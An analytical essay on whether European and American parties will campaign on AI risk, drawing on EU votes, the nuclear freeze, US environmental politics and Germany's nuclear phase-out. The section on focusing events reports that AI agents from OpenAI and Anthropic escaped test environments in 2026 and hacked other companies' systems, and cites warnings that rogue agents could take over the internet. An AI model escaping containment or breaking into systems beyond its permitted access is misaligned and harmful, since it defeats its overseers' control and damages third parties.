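The right did start to move away from the centre. Parliament had adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 with only 45 votes against and 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In June, 174 members abstained on the final deal, 135 of them from the three groups furthest to the right. Many of those 135 had probably voted for the earlier version. They may have thought the final deal cut too few rules, or not wanted to help the centre pass it. Either way, abstaining is a cautious way to disagree that gives voters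 little idea of what a party would do instead.

### France, the Netherlands and Sweden

French members accounted for a third of the abstentions in June 2026, and only 7 of the 73 who voted supported the deal. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* reports that the Patriots, the group that includes Marine Le Pen's National Rally, refused to back it, while most of the French liberals and Socialists abstained. These parties agree on very little at home, so their shared reluctance suggests that France has a national argument about AI rules. But none of them emerged from the vote with a position that voters could easily distinguish from the others'.

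The Dutch politician Pieter Omtzigt gained from a scandal involving an algorithm, but he campaigned on honest and competent government rather than on algorithms. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm that scored people by risk, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat who had helped to expose it, later founded his own party, which won 20 of the 150 seats in parliament in 2023 and lost them all two years later. The scandal also led Dutch politicians to associate the dangers of automated systems with discrimination by the state, which is a different concern from losing control of a frontier model.

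In Sweden, a governing party took a distinct position in favor of delaying regulation. In June 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, a conservative, called for the EU to pause the AI Act because companies would have to follow it before common standards existed. He objected that the rules were confusing, so a supporter of AI safety could have responded by asking for the standards to be finished sooner.

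### Why the issue has stayed quiet

One explanation is that AI rules are already set at the EU level. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a national party can't promise voters its own licensing system for frontier AI without conflicting with EU law. Few people follow the European Parliament closely enough to know which group wrote which rule. Parties would also struggle to alarm voters about a problem that every large party claims to have under control. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Parliament's documents treated AI as something politicians could govern effectively, and that this hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release.

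Parties sometimes still compete over an issue after the EU has legislated on it. The EU's decision to stop sales of new petrol and diesel cars from 2035 became a campaign issue almost as soon as it passed, and the centre-right promised to revise it. Drivers could see what that law would cost them, whereas the EU's duties on frontier models apply to a handful of companies, most of them American, and not to the average voter.

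A second explanation is that European politicians worry more about falling behind than about catastrophe. In the speeches Chueri and Törnberg studied, 55 percent of the responses to AI involved promoting or investing in it, and 22 percent involved regulating or restricting it. Parties in government were especially positive about AI. Many European businesses depend on American models, and a party that proposed to restrict those models would have to explain what people should use instead.

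This explains the tone of European debate well but the silence about AI risk less well. Dependence on foreign companies could equally be a reason to demand strict control of them, particularly for nationalists. Competitiveness and safety also do not have to conflict. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a shared European laboratory that would both help Europe catch up and work on making frontier AI safe. A party could campaign on that without sounding hostile to technology.

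The shortage of European frontier companies probably matters too. It makes strict rules cheaper for Europe, because foreign companies pay most of the cost. France and Germany, which had companies to protect, resisted the rules for powerful models, although Italy joined them without a company as prominent as Mistral. But the shortage also leaves politicians without a local opponent. Alex Bores became famous in New York because AI investors spent millions against him. European parties rely much more on public funding than American ones do, and France bans companies from donating to them, so the industry mostly makes its case to officials in private.

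These explanations would not be enough if the large parties disagreed, but those parties agreed early. In Meguid's terms, they adopted the issue before a challenger had raised it. Smaller parties could then only ask for more of what the EU had already done, which is a weak campaign message. A large party could change this by trying to repeal the duties on frontier models themselves, because its rivals would then have something to defend.

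## How earlier technological dangers found a party

Nuclear weapons, pollution and nuclear power all frightened many voters before AI did, and campaigners looked for a party that would act on each. American Democrats backed a freeze on nuclear weapons in 1984 and lost 49 of the 50 states. Over several decades they became the party associated with environmental protection, but lost almost all Republican support for new environmental laws. In Germany, the Greens helped pass a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel, the conservative chancellor, delayed the phase-out, then adopted it after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan.

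### How politicians and voters divide over an issue

Most political issues interest only specialists and the people they directly affect. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, tried to explain how an issue occasionally comes to divide the parties, a theory they developed further in their 1989 book *Issue Evolution*. They described four steps:

1. Politicians in the two parties move apart on the issue.
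2. Voters notice that the parties differ.
3. Voters who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less.
4. The parties' supporters end up with different opinions on the issue, as some people change party and new voters choose one.

Democrats and Republicans switched positions on racial desegregation during the 1960s. In the 1940s and 1950s, Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats, many of whom came from the segregated South. The switch followed the 1958 elections, in which liberal Democrats won many northern Senate seats from Republicans. Voters took a while to notice. In 1960 interviewers asked which party was more likely to make sure that black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. About 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans and 56 percent saw no difference. The first notable change among the parties' supporters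 came in 1963.

Carmines and Stimson estimated the delay by comparing votes in Congress with surveys from 1945 to 1980. In simplified form, they found:

change in voters' perception = 0.58 × change in the Senate gap four years earlier

The Senate gap is the difference between the parties' average scores on race. Voters' perception is the share who thought Democrats were more liberal on race, minus the share who thought Republicans were. When the gap grew by 10 points, voters' perception tended to rise by about 6 points four years later.

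The order of events fits the theory, but it doesn't prove that politicians caused the change, because the civil rights movement was pressuring politicians and voters at the same time. The estimate also relies on only 15 surveys. Carmines and Stimson themselves thought such changes were "almost unknowable" in advance, since politicians raise many issues and voters ignore most of them.

By this account, AI in 2026 looks a lot like race in 1960. In March most voters saw no difference between the parties on AI or trusted neither. Politicians have started to disagree in speeches, but the Senate voted almost unanimously to let states keep regulating AI. If the parties first split over a frontier AI bill in 2027, voters would begin to sort themselves in about 2031, assuming a four-year delay. That date is very uncertain, since the delay is based on one issue in an era when most Americans got their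 news from newspapers and three television networks.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons unilaterally. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, persuaded them to call instead for an agreement under which the Soviet Union would stop too. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she thought most Americans would support a freeze on those terms. Her change answered the objection that the United States would stop building weapons while its rival continued. Critics of an AI pause now make a similar objection about China.

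Forsberg planned to win over peace groups, then larger organisations and the public, and to enter electoral politics last. Local activists moved sooner, putting the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns. It won even in 30 of the 33 communities there that voted for Ronald Reagan, according to historian Henry Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*.

Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of winning a nuclear war brought the nuclear freeze campaign many more supporters. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze by Wittner's count, while Time's *In town meetings, citizens take a stand against nuclear arms* gives 161 of 192. On 12 June, nearly a million people marched in New York. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) reports that the freeze won that autumn in nine of the ten states that voted on it, with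 more than eleven million votes. Polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent.

The freeze movement could offer Democrats volunteers and respectable allies. Most large churches and 25 national unions endorsed the freeze. Some supporters linked it to more familiar concerns, much as candidates now do with AI. The New York marchers called on the government to "fund human needs". In its 1984 resolution *Nuclear Weapons Freeze*, AFSCME, a large public employees' union, blamed the arms build-up for cuts to domestic programmes.

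Freeze campaigners had little leverage over politicians because many supporters voted on other issues. In November 1982 Californians approved the freeze by 52 to 48 percent. On the same day they elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed it, to the Senate over Jerry Brown, a Democrat who supported it. Some people must have voted for both the freeze and Wilson.

The nuclear freeze had some Republican support in Congress at first. Senator Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution with the Democrat Edward Kennedy. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* reports that seven Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for a freeze resolution. In August 1982 the full House voted 204 to 202 to replace the freeze with a resolution closer to Reagan's policy, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress*.

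After Democrats gained seats in the midterms, the House passed a freeze resolution on 4 May 1983 by 278 to 149. It had spent more than 40 hours on amendments, and both sides claimed victory (Time, *A freeze vote that wasn't*). Each side had grounds to, since the resolution left negotiators to decide "when and how" to freeze weapons and let the United States keep modernising its own until both countries had ratified an agreement (Voteview, *98th Congress*). It was also non-binding. Later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate set aside Kennedy's version in October by 58 to 40 (Voteview).

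Voting for a nuclear freeze was weak evidence of commitment because it required a party to give up little. A member could please the freeze campaign one week and vote to fund a missile the next. A Democratic House could likewise pass a resolution about human control of AI and then decline to require safety tests.

The Reagan administration campaigned against the state freeze referendums, and Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement, though the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. One anonymous memo suggested using abortion to divide the Catholic bishops who opposed the arms race. Other advisers preferred to borrow the movement's language. In April 1982 Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. The following March he proposed a missile shield, known as the Strategic Defense Initiative,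 which let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze.

The freeze reached the Democratic platform in 1984, and the party wrote that it "intends to lead" on preventing nuclear war. A brochure for Walter Mondale, reproduced in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary*, promised he would negotiate a "mutual and verifiable freeze". His rival Gary Hart supported a version that allowed some modernisation, according to Time. Democrats therefore showed at least two of the five signs that a party has adopted an issue: a platform commitment and leaders who raised it.

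Maar thinks Mondale failed to make arms control a defining issue and that his party was only lukewarm about the freeze. Both claims are plausible, but Mondale would probably have lost anyway, because the economy was growing quickly. The freeze was also a less useful issue by 1984. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made Americans less willing to trust it, and Reagan was talking about cooperation. Press coverage of the freeze fell sharply after 1983.

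The movement may have had more effect on Reagan than on the Democrats' fortunes. In 1987 he signed a treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. Wittner credits Gorbachev and public pressure, while other historians emphasise Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, an online essay that uses the freeze as a precedent for AI protests, estimates that protest raised the chance of Reagan's change of direction by 20 to 40 percentage points, and the chance of the later treaties by 5 to 15. These are rough guesses, but protesters could plausibly influence a president's position more easily than an agreement between two superpowers.

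### The American environment

Both parties initially supported environmental protection. Republican President Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, partly because he expected his opponent in the next election to be Senator Edmund Muskie, a Democrat known for his work on pollution. In 1972 the Clean Water Act passed the Senate by 86 to 0 and the House by 366 to 11, according to *Environmental Scorecard* (2015). Nixon vetoed it because of its cost, and the House overrode him by 247 to 23.

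Polluted rivers, smog and oil spills had made environmental damage easy to see, and about 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970. Environmental groups could also threaten politicians' re-election. That year, Environmental Action named a "Dirty Dozen" of House members with poor environmental records, and seven of them lost their seats. Neither party wanted to oppose a popular movement, so both competed to act.

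The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, has scored members of Congress since 1970 by how often they take its side on selected votes. In 1980 House Democrats averaged 54 percent and House Republicans 37 percent (Dykstra 2021, *Keeping score on the environment*). By 2016 the averages were 94 and 5 percent (Inside Climate News, *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues, Group Says*), widening the gap from 17 points to 89. Senate Republicans averaged 1 percent in 2017 (Eos, *Environmental Ratings Lowest Ever for Congressional Republicans*).

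The League chooses different votes each year, but choosing more divisive ones could hardly have widened the gap so much. A chart published by LSE (2024) shows the parties' scores moving apart faster after 1990, well after the Reagan administration had begun to attack environmental rules.

David Karol's theory about groups in party coalitions helps explain the division. Oil, coal and mining companies and western ranchers wanted fewer rules and gained influence among Republicans, while environmental organisations worked increasingly with Democrats. Karol's *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* finds that party affiliation has mattered more and more to the environmental voting scores of members of Congress since the late 1970s. Republicans also replaced conservative southern Democrats, and many moderate north-eastern Republicans left Congress.

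Environmental protection may also have become partisan because the parties were dividing on other issues too. *Elite-level issue dynamics*, a study of House votes from 1971 to 2008, warns that a growing gap between the parties does not by itself establish issue evolution. Researchers also have to check whether the issue created a new division or merged with an old one. Pollution rules fit easily into the existing argument about how much government should regulate business, and so would rules for AI companies. AI risk could therefore become partisan even if neither party tried to make it a signature issue.

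Voters came to trust Democrats more on the environment, but the issue has seldom been among their top concerns in national elections, so this trust has probably won the party few votes. The effect on policy has been mixed. Democrats kept pursuing environmental laws when they held power, as Patrick Egan would expect of a party that owns an issue. In 2022 they passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes. Three years later, a Republican Congress repealed many of its clean energy tax credits. The laws of the 1970s have lasted much better, probably in part because both parties helped to pass them.

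### Nuclear power in Germany

German opposition to nuclear power began in the 1970s with people who lived near planned reactors. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident in the United States, hundreds of thousands marched in Bonn and Hannover. DW's *Germany's nuclear phaseout explained* describes anti-nuclear feeling as one of the main reasons the Green party was founded in 1980. The Greens entered the national parliament three years later with 5.6 percent of the vote, a share that would probably have won them no seats in an American election.

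The Greens soon became a threat to the Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in government and risked losing younger voters over it. The Social Democrats called for a phase-out in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. In 1998, the Social Democrat Gerhard Schröder needed the Greens' seats to form a government.

Schröder's coalition negotiated a phaseout with the power companies instead of imposing one. In 2000 the two sides agreed to limit existing plants to about 32 years of operation and build no new ones, according to The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout*. Parliament made the agreement law in 2002. Many activists had wanted the plants to close sooner, but the slow timetable made the plan easier for the industry to accept.

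Merkel's Christian Democrats wanted to reverse Germany's nuclear phase-out. She said in 2006 that it was "absurd" to shut down safe plants that emitted no carbon dioxide, and her party campaigned in 2009 on keeping them open. In 2010 her government extended the lives of seven plants by 8 years and those of the other ten by 14. About 40,000 people protested in Berlin.

An earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant on 11 March 2011. Three days later Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended planned extensions to German reactors' operating lives, and the government soon took the seven oldest reactors offline. On 27 March the Greens won 24 percent of the vote in Baden-Württemberg, a wealthy state that the Christian Democrats had governed for almost 58 years, and Winfried Kretschmann became Germany's first Green state premier. DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout* links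 the result to the disaster, though voters were also angry about an expensive railway project in Stuttgart. In June parliament voted 513 to 79 to close every nuclear plant by the end of 2022.

Jürgen Maier notes in *Power politics in Germany* that some people thought Merkel's change of position on nuclear power was revolutionary and others called it a stunt. She said an accident in a country as technologically advanced as Japan had changed her view of the risk. That may well be true, but she also had an electoral reason to act. Most Germans already opposed nuclear power, and her party was about to face an election in a state where its premier was one of the technology's strongest supporters.

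The Greens got most of the policy they wanted but could not keep all the voters that policy had attracted. They polled above 20 percent nationally in the spring of 2011 and won 8.4 percent at the next general election, in 2013. Merkel had removed their clearest disagreement with her party, though the Greens also ran a poor campaign that year, with unpopular tax proposals. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* quotes the historian Joachim Radkau, who thinks Germany's strong anti-nuclear movement and strong Green party are "obviously causally related". The foundation is affiliated with the Greens, but his claim is hard to dispute. The movement gained votes in parliament through the party, which drew members and a purpose from it.

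Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Greens still oppose nuclear power but now talk more about the economic benefits of giving it up, according to the Bertelsmann Foundation. Even a party founded partly to oppose a technological danger may change its message when voters worry more about prices.

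### How far AI risk resembles these cases

Closing a nuclear reactor dealt with both its neighbours' objections and the risk of a disaster. Data centres are visible too, but most concessions that would satisfy their neighbours would not make the AI inside any safer. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* suggests that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement, which linked immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term danger. That worked partly because burning less fuel reduces both.

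The AI safety movement is also much smaller than the earlier ones. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) reports that little more than 1,000 people had committed to a planned march in Washington. More might turn up, but nearly a million marched for a nuclear freeze. Several members of Congress now support an AI pause, which is an advantage campaigners lacked a few years ago. In a discussion under *Efficacy of AI Activism*, the essay's author had given the shortage of powerful politicians who supported a pause as a reason for pessimism about AI protests.

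PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that a movement must build its capacity before a political opportunity arrives. PauseAI was asking for donations at the time, but the German case supports its argument. Merkel could change course quickly in 2011 because the Greens and their allies had spent three decades building public support and had already worked out how a phase-out would operate. The American freeze is a partial counterexample, since it grew from a four-page proposal to a national movement in about two years. But it relied heavily on existing churches and peace groups, and lost momentum almost as fast.

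AI companies are harder to bargain with than Germany's power companies were. Germany had a limited number of ageing reactors, and their owners could accept a fixed closing date in exchange for years of income. Frontier AI companies are growing and expect their most valuable products to come later, so a ban on those products would cost them much more. But they are also less united. Anthropic funds a group that supports AI regulation, whereas missile manufacturers did not pay for the freeze campaign. A party could therefore find allies within the AI industry.

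Experts agreed about the basic danger of nuclear weapons, which had destroyed two cities in 1945, and argued mainly about how to prevent a war. AI experts still disagree about whether a catastrophe is likely, which gives politicians more room to dismiss the risk. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a similar disagreement over whether nuclear arms control is a helpful comparison or a distraction from what is new about AI. But even if AI experts came to agree, the parties might not. Climate scientists became more certain that humans were warming the planet in the same decades that Republicans turned against environmental laws.

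Parties took years to respond to most of these dangers. Four years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the Democrats' 1984 platform, and more than two decades between the German marches of 1979 and the phase-out law. Nuclear reactors changed little in that time, but frontier AI changes within months, and Andy Burnham has warned that it may soon improve itself with little human help. If he is right, a party that builds its reputation at the usual speed could win voters' trust on AI risk too late to do much about it. Existing state laws could shorten the process, as Germany's 2002 law did, because legislators can strengthen a reporting or audit requirement faster than they can create one.

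## Events and incentives that could make a party campaign on AI risk

A disaster can make a party respond to a dangerous technology much faster than usual, as the Fukushima accident did in Germany. Nothing in AI in 2026 was on that scale. In July, two companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' computers. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Politicians reacted strongly, but voters' opinions seem to have changed much less.

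### Why some disasters change the agenda

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", disasters that make the public and politicians pay attention to a problem. He defines them as sudden and fairly rare. They do harm, or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or group. Officials and the public learn about them at almost the same time, so officials can't deal with them quietly first.

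Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. Interest groups often mobilised afterwards, some trying to draw more people into the argument and others trying to keep it small.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked for 14 years over spill cleanup rules when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Birkland credits public outrage over the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had less concrete results. Its effects were hard to see, and people already disagreed so strongly about nuclear power that each side could fit the accident into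 its existing argument.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes three conditions that must hold at the same time: officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the political situation favours action. An accident usually meets only the first condition, and attention alone isn't enough to produce a law.

Birkland's research mostly covers what governments discuss, not what parties campaign on. Congress passed its 1990 oil spill law with no votes against the final version, so oil spills did not become either party's issue. A disaster is more likely to give one party an issue if the other party resists responding to it.

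### The incidents and the slowdown calls

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that agents had left their test environments and hacked into other companies during cybersecurity tests, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. On 23 July, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reported that some people saw the incident as a "warning shot".

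These incidents fit Birkland's definition only partly. They were sudden and suggested worse could follow. But the direct victims were a few technology companies that most voters had never heard of, and the developers knew what had happened before the public did. In these respects, the incidents resembled Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez.

Several warnings about AI came within a few days in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and the company published a report about criminals and state-sponsored groups using its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, arguing that companies needed to pace their development of AI. He warned that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little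 as six months. Elon Musk agreed an hour later, OpenAI's Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

Amodei argued that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, people would know the talk of slowing down was a bid to capture regulators or "an election-season psyop".

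After an industrial accident, the industry usually tries to contain the argument. In September, some of the AI industry's most powerful leaders issued a statement that expanded the argument over AI risk, and President Trump tried to contain it. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was not united.

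### How politicians and voters reacted

Democrats responded first. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 11 August, in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, that 51 of them had signed letters asking the companies to explain the escapes and calling for congressional hearings. Coxon's resignation prompted further calls for legislation, again mostly from Democrats. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and comprehensive testing. Some legislators also asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session to deal with AI.

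Berkowitz thought that legislators, 51 days before an election, had suddenly realised they could gain politically by cracking down. That may be true of many of them, but it still shows how much the politics of AI had changed since August, when most possible Democratic presidential candidates avoided a question about pausing AI.

The evidence on voters is weaker. In May, before the incidents, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast. In late September, Labow put the figure at 64 percent of adults. The pollsters use different methods, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell, but it gives no sign of a large rise.

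Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from when the pollster asked the same question in March. It also found that 38 percent were very concerned that AI could threaten human survival and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. There is no earlier reading on this second question, so the poll can't show how much of that concern was new.

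Concern about AI causing human extinction has grown more partisan since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found in mid-September that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Liberals could have become more worried for many reasons, including their dislike of an administration that promotes AI.

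Some voters had been following the news. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) describes an ordinary meeting that weekend between Democratic congresswoman Analilia Mejia and her constituents in suburban New Jersey. They asked about data centres but also about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. One meeting can't show what voters across the country thought, but few politicians would have heard that question a year earlier.

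A more harmful event could change opinion much faster. In a June discussion hosted by the online magazine The Argument, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it might take a crisis to raise AI's salience. The magazine's director of political data, Lakshya Jain, compared this with the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls had shown that ending it was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison is imperfect because voters in 2022 already knew which party supported abortion rights. After an AI disaster, voters might blame the president's party without knowing what Democrats would have done differently.

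### When a party gains by speaking first

A party thinking of campaigning on AI risk also has to consider what its rival will do. The table below uses invented figures to illustrate this. Each party either emphasises AI risk or ignores it. Each figure is a party's change in vote share, in tenths of a percentage point, compared with an election in which neither party mentions the subject.

| | Republicans emphasise AI risk | Republicans ignore it |
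|---|---|---|
| Democrats emphasise AI risk | Democrats −1, Republicans −7 | Democrats +3, Republicans −5 |
| Democrats ignore it | Democrats −2, Republicans −4 | Democrats 0, Republicans 0 |

The example assumes that voters trust Democrats slightly more on AI, so Democrats take 5 from Republicans if they alone raise the issue, while Republicans take only 2 if they alone do. If both parties raise it, Democrats have an advantage of 1. Democrats also lose 2 by talking about AI risk, because they have less time to talk about prices and may lose some donors. Republicans lose 6 by talking about it, because they also have to contradict Trump.

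Republicans do best by ignoring the issue whatever Democrats do, so Democrats can safely raise it first and gain 3. Trump's hold on his party makes this possible.

Suppose a new Republican nominee reduces what his party loses by speaking about AI risk from 6 to 3. If Democrats speak, Republicans now lose 4 by copying them and 5 by staying silent, so they copy, which leaves Democrats with −1. If Democrats expect this, they are better off saying nothing. Republicans have no reason to start either, because speaking alone would bring them a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, so both parties stay silent even though the danger worries most voters.

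They also stay silent if few people vote on the issue. For example, if Democrats could gain only 1 by being the only party to speak, that wouldn't make up for the 2 they would lose by speaking.

A focusing event raises the number of votes at stake without necessarily increasing the downsides of campaigning on AI. Even with Trump in charge, Republicans in this example would copy Democrats once the votes at stake rose by more than half. Democrats would still gain after being copied only if the votes at stake more than doubled. So a moderate scare could leave Democrats worse off than if they had stayed silent, while a disaster could make campaigning on AI worthwhile for both parties.

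Issue ownership also affects whether Republicans would copy Democrats. If voters trusted Democrats so much that Democrats kept an advantage of 3 when both parties spoke, copying would save Republicans only 2 votes. That is less than their reduced cost of 3, so they wouldn't do it. A party with a strong reputation on an issue has less to fear from imitators, but it has to speak about the issue for years to build that reputation.

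Real candidates do often take up the same subjects. Lee Sigelman and Emmett Buell measured this in *Avoidance or Engagement?* (2004), a study of presidential campaigns from 1960 to 2000. They compared the share of attention each side gave to each issue:

convergence = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two sides' shares)

Suppose one candidate spends 50 percent of her attention on prices, 30 on health care and 20 on AI, and the other spends 50 on prices, 40 on immigration and 10 on AI. The differences are 0, 30, 40 and 10, which add up to 80. Half of that, subtracted from 100, gives a convergence of 60. Sigelman and Buell found an average of about 75, much higher than one would expect if candidates only talked about issues they owned.

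In *The Dynamics of Issue Ownership in Presidential Campaigns* (2004), David Damore also found candidates using the other party's issues in television ads. He linked the choice to circumstances such as a candidate's standing in the race. If these findings apply to AI, Democrats are unlikely to keep a popular position on it to themselves for long. Republicans copied them on data centres within weeks.

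### Democrats claim the issue

A major party could plausibly come to campaign on AI risk in four ways. The first is that Democrats use their new majorities to become the party of AI safety. Representative Greg Casar called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", and Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would issue so many subpoenas that they would need new forests for the paper.

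Some of the new members have a record on AI. *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* (Marwick, 2026) cites Manny Rutinel, who co-sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive state AI law, and then won a Republican-held House seat. But two of the night's biggest upset winners, Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Annie Andrews in South Carolina, had called for a moratorium on data centres, which doesn't commit either of them to a position on frontier AI.

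In *The AI backlash needs a plan*, Newton (2026) warns that Democrats could repeat their failure to regulate social media. From 2018, Congress spent about four years summoning executives such as Mark Zuckerberg and producing reports and bills. It eventually banned TikTok, but nobody enforced the ban, and there is still no comprehensive privacy law. Juries and state attorneys general achieved more, including a settlement of roughly $17 billion with Meta.

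Newton blames this partly on the lack of a clear goal. Members of Congress talked about making social media "safe" without agreeing on whether that meant less bullying, fewer notifications or stricter privacy. He thinks AI is similar, because voters gave Democrats a mandate against data centres and billionaires but not for any particular policy. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which wants regulation of frontier AI, but his account of Congress's record is hard to dispute.

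One weakness in the parallel with social media is that voters in both parties agree more about controlling AI. Republicans often complained that social media companies removed too much content, while Democrats complained that they removed too little, so even a clear goal might not have produced a law. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Democrats could make that requirement their goal. If they just hold hearings, voters may remember only that Democrats were angry about AI.

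### A Republican nominee changes course

A Republican nominee in 2028 could also take up AI risk, and would start with more support than the party's current position suggests. Forty-four percent of conservatives worry that AI could end humanity, and that share has hardly changed since 2023 despite Trump's enthusiasm for the technology.

Senator Josh Hawley has been trying out an argument that such a candidate might use. At a hearing called "Rogue AI", which he chaired on 30 September, he said AI developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He also said that Altman had declined an invitation to testify.

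Liability is a natural policy for a conservative because it relies on courts and personal responsibility and needs no new agency. Testing would do more to prevent a catastrophe, and Hawley also has a testing bill. Senators at his hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, and a nominee would also face the objection that it would.

The nominee would also have to win primaries in which many voters still follow Trump. In the example above, Republicans take up the issue only if doing so becomes less politically damaging or more votes are at stake. A serious incident could bring about both changes, because it would give a candidate a reason to disagree with the president. Without one, Republicans seem considerably less likely than Democrats to campaign on AI risk in 2028.

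### Both parties pass a law

Congress could pass a frontier AI law that both parties support, which would leave them less to campaign on. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted the day after the election that Congress would do this in the first few months of 2027. He expected the new law to be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan proposal for national transparency rules, and to override fewer state laws. The new law would require tests and government approval for the most powerful models.

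Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans. Hashim thinks they can find them, because the defeat will embolden Republicans to disagree with Trump and because members now have less reason to fear the industry's super PACs. He also thinks Trump might sign, because Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him to defeat, and because AI companies will probably soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president.

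The four Republican votes seem achievable, since more than a dozen Republican lawmakers have said they take AI's risks seriously. The timing is more doubtful. Democrats haven't agreed on a bill, and requiring approval before release would be much stricter than any state law they have passed. Trump called the danger a hoax less than two months before Hashim wrote, and Hashim acknowledges that "nothing is certain" with Trump.

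But interest in AI may fade while a party waits. In *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen recalls that an earlier chance to regulate AI, after ChatGPT appeared, lasted about six months. If the interest that began in September lasts as long, it will fade around March 2027. That is only a rough guide, because AI companies keep having new incidents.

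If Trump signed a bill, both parties could claim credit, as they did for the environmental laws of the early 1970s. Democrats could still ask for stricter rules, but they would have trouble convincing voters that Republicans had done nothing. If he vetoed it, Democrats could point to a specific bill he had blocked, which would help them campaign on AI risk. Some Democrats might therefore prefer a strict bill he would veto to a weaker one he would sign.

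### Campaigns stay with data centres and jobs

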